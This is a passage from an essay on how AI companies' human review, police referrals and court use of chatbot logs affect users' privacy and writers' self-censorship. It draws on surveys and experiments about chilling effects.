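Intimate material can also disturb reviewers because they feel they are intruding. Business Insider reported in 2025 that workers at xAI had transcribed users' sexual conversations with its chatbot Grok to improve its voice features. One former worker said it felt like eavesdropping, because the users clearly didn't realise that people were listening. It makes little difference to a user whether people are listening for safety or product development, but the company can justify safety work by pointing to a possible victim. It has no comparable justification for transcribing sexual roleplay without clear consent.

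It is uncertain how harmful text is to reviewers compared with images. Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 content moderators in a 2024 study and found that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those with more frequent exposure to disturbing material reported more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma. Supportive colleagues appeared to help. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they couldn't establish that the material caused the distress. Many moderators also see photographs and videos, which a reviewer of stories would not.

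### Creative prompts in investigations and court

Police can also take an interest in harmless writing. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI to identify a user from ChatGPT prompts. Investigators were looking for the administrator of child abuse sites on the dark web. The suspect had told an undercover agent about two of his prompts. One asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. The other had produced a humorous poem in the style of Donald Trump.

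The stories were harmless, but police wanted them because an unusual prompt can identify the person who wrote it. The warrant also sought the user's other conversations and account details. The request was targeted, a judge had approved it, and the case was serious. But the request worked only because OpenAI had kept the text in a form that could be traced to an account. If several people had asked for similar crossovers, the search could have turned up their accounts too.

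Prosecutors used creative material more directly in the case of the Palisades Fire, which devastated part of Los Angeles in January 2025. When they charged a man with starting the original blaze, they publicised a picture he had asked ChatGPT to make several months earlier. His prompt described a dystopian painting with a burning forest and a crowd running from the flames. He denied the charge. The government also relied on evidence about his movements and behaviour that night, which is more informative than the picture. Many people ask for images of burning forests, so the prompt alone should barely change the estimated probability of arson, even though it can look like a confession after a fire.

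Readers' expectations seem to influence how literally they take a text. In *The threatening nature of "rap" music* (2016), Adam Dunbar, Charis Kubrin and Nicholas Scurich gave people violent lyrics from an old folk song. Participants who believed the lyrics were rap found them more offensive and more likely to be literally true than those who believed they were country. A reviewer who believes a classifier has found a potential killer may read a thriller with similar suspicion. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI companies' reviewers, but it would be easy to test by mixing unflagged stories into their work without marking them.

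California tries to limit the problem in court. Under a law in force since 2023, a judge deciding whether to admit someone's creative expression must treat it as weak evidence of literal truth unless, for example, it closely resembles the crime or contains details that weren't public. The judge must also consider whether jurors will take it as proof of a violent character. A private story should qualify, since the law's definition of creative expression doesn't require publication. But the protection applies only in court, so a company's reviewer can refer the author, and police can question her, long before a judge considers the story.

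The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may make it easier to obtain chats in civil cases. OpenAI argued that the Stored Communications Act prohibited the release of the attacker's logs, which the province of British Columbia wanted opened. According to The Canadian Press, the judge found that the company had failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT. She also dismissed its reference to the province's privacy law, noting that no person or institution from British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest.

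The public interest in these logs is unusually strong, and the user is dead. A novelist in a contract dispute would have much better reasons to keep her drafts sealed. But if other courts conclude that the act doesn't cover chatbots, she would lose the federal protection that many emails have and would have to rely on a judge's discretion. OpenAI's position is also awkward because it had read these chats for its own purposes and later refused to share them with the provincial government, so it was partly defending its own privacy in court.

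### Whether writers censor themselves

Leaks and referrals affect identifiable people, but self-censorship is harder to observe because it consists of what people don't write. PEN America's *Chilling Effects* (2013), the best-known survey of writers, covered more than 520 of the organisation's American members a few months after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US government surveillance. Sixteen percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic because of the surveillance, and another 11% had seriously considered it. Sixteen percent also said they had avoided searching for or visiting websites on topics that might look suspicious.

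The figure on searches may be more relevant to a novelist researching an arson scene. But PEN's members chose whether to respond, and those worried about surveillance probably had more reason to. The survey also took place at the height of the Snowden coverage and relied on people's own reports of what they had avoided. Even if the true figure among all writers were a quarter as high, it would be 4%, which is a lot of writers.

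PEN repeated the survey internationally in 2014 with 772 writers in 50 countries. In countries rated politically free, 34% said they had avoided a topic or seriously considered avoiding it because of government surveillance, compared with 61% in countries rated not free. The comparison suggests that people's fear depends partly on what the watcher can do to them. A company that can only withhold a paragraph should frighten writers less than one that can send their names to police.

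Jonathon Penney measured behaviour directly in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). He chose 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, using a list of words that the US Department of Homeland Security monitored on social media. He compared the articles' monthly views before and after the Snowden revelations of June 2013, over 32 months in total. Views dropped suddenly, by roughly 20% to 30% depending on the calculation, and the earlier upward trend turned into a decline. The comparison groups of articles didn't show the same sudden drop.

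Penney's page-view counts are better evidence than a survey because the readers didn't know anyone was studying them. The counts can't completely rule out other causes, since interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. Because they measure views rather than people, they also can't show whether many readers stayed away or a smaller number read much less. Reading an encyclopedia also differs from writing a story, because a reader who avoids an article about car bombs loses some knowledge, while a novelist might just change where a murder takes place.

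Both PEN and Penney studied fear of governments. An older experiment, *It's only a computer* (2014), is more relevant to the difference between software and a human reader. Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 adults to be interviewed by an animated character on a screen. They told some participants that a computer controlled the character and others that a person did. A person actually controlled it for some participants in each group, so the researchers could separate the effects of what people believed and how well the character performed. People who thought they were talking only to a computer reported less fear of disclosing personal information and tried less to make a good impression. Observers also rated them as more willing to disclose.

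The experiment supports Posner's view that software is less intrusive than a human reader. It also suggests that human review can do harm even if nobody ever leaks or reports a story, because people hold back when they believe a person is present. However, the participants answered personal questions in a laboratory, and the human was there for the whole conversation. A small chance that someone will read a flagged chapter later might have a much weaker effect.

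Recent research on chatbots suggests that many users don't know who can read their text. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 users for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024). Some removed or changed personal details, but others felt they had to give up privacy to get a useful answer. Many misunderstood what happened to their data. In 2025, Jabari Kwesi and colleagues published a study of 21 people who used general chatbots for mental health. Some wrongly believed that therapists' confidentiality rules covered their chats. Both samples are too small to estimate how common these mistakes are. The Florida woman's reported remark about a diary suggests that such mistakes continued after a year of publicity about police referrals.

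Any fair arrangement requires a company to tell users clearly about human review, but some of them will probably write less freely once they know. Hiding the monitoring would keep self-censorship low, but it would be indefensible. A company can reduce both secrecy and self-censorship by reviewing less and explaining exactly when it reviews. A user has less to fear if she knows that a person will read her text only after a specific real-world threat than if she knows only that the company may read anything "for safety".

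### What nobody has counted

The public doesn't know what happened to the people OpenAI reported to police in 2026. Some may have been about to kill someone. Others may have been visited by a puzzled officer, taken to hospital during a crisis, or never contacted because the police had no time. If police told a company the outcomes, it could publish the number of cases in each group without identifying anyone. It could also publish how many referrals involved text that the user described as fiction.

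Averted harms are difficult to count even with full access. If police take away a man's gun and he hurts nobody, they can't know whether he would have hurt someone otherwise. Researchers could roughly estimate how much harm referrals prevent by comparing similar cases just above and just below a company's referral threshold, but they would need several years of data and a stable threshold. Serious violence is also so rare that the comparison might miss a real effect.

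Companies could learn more about the cases they dismiss by having outsiders follow up a random sample. If an auditor checked 3,000 dismissed cases and found no later violence, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that dismissed 100,000 flags a year could be missing up to 100 dangerous people. Companies would still learn much more from the audit than from waiting for another killer's logs to become public.

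Outside investigators have had difficulty getting information. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge case, and the company asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A company can't expect people to trust its judgement about private chats if no independent body can see how it reached its decisions, even if it has legitimate objections to a particular request.

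The cases that become public are a biased sample. When a company fails to report someone who goes on to kill, lawsuits, an inquest and months of news coverage follow. A novelist whom a company wrongly reports may never learn where the police got her name, and if she does, she may not want to tell a journalist what she wrote. Successful interventions can also stay secret, because police protect the privacy of victims and people in crisis. Public pressure on companies will tend to reflect the cases people hear about, and since February 2026 it has mostly been pressure to report more.

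Stories that people never write because they fear review leave the least evidence. An AI company could measure some of this effect by telling randomly chosen volunteers that a person might read any chapter its software flagged, and truthfully telling others that nobody would. Researchers could then compare how long each group kept writing, which subjects they dropped and whether independent readers found one group's stories duller. Without such an experiment, the company can't tell from its data whether a writer abandoned a novel about an arsonist because she read about police referrals or because she got bored.
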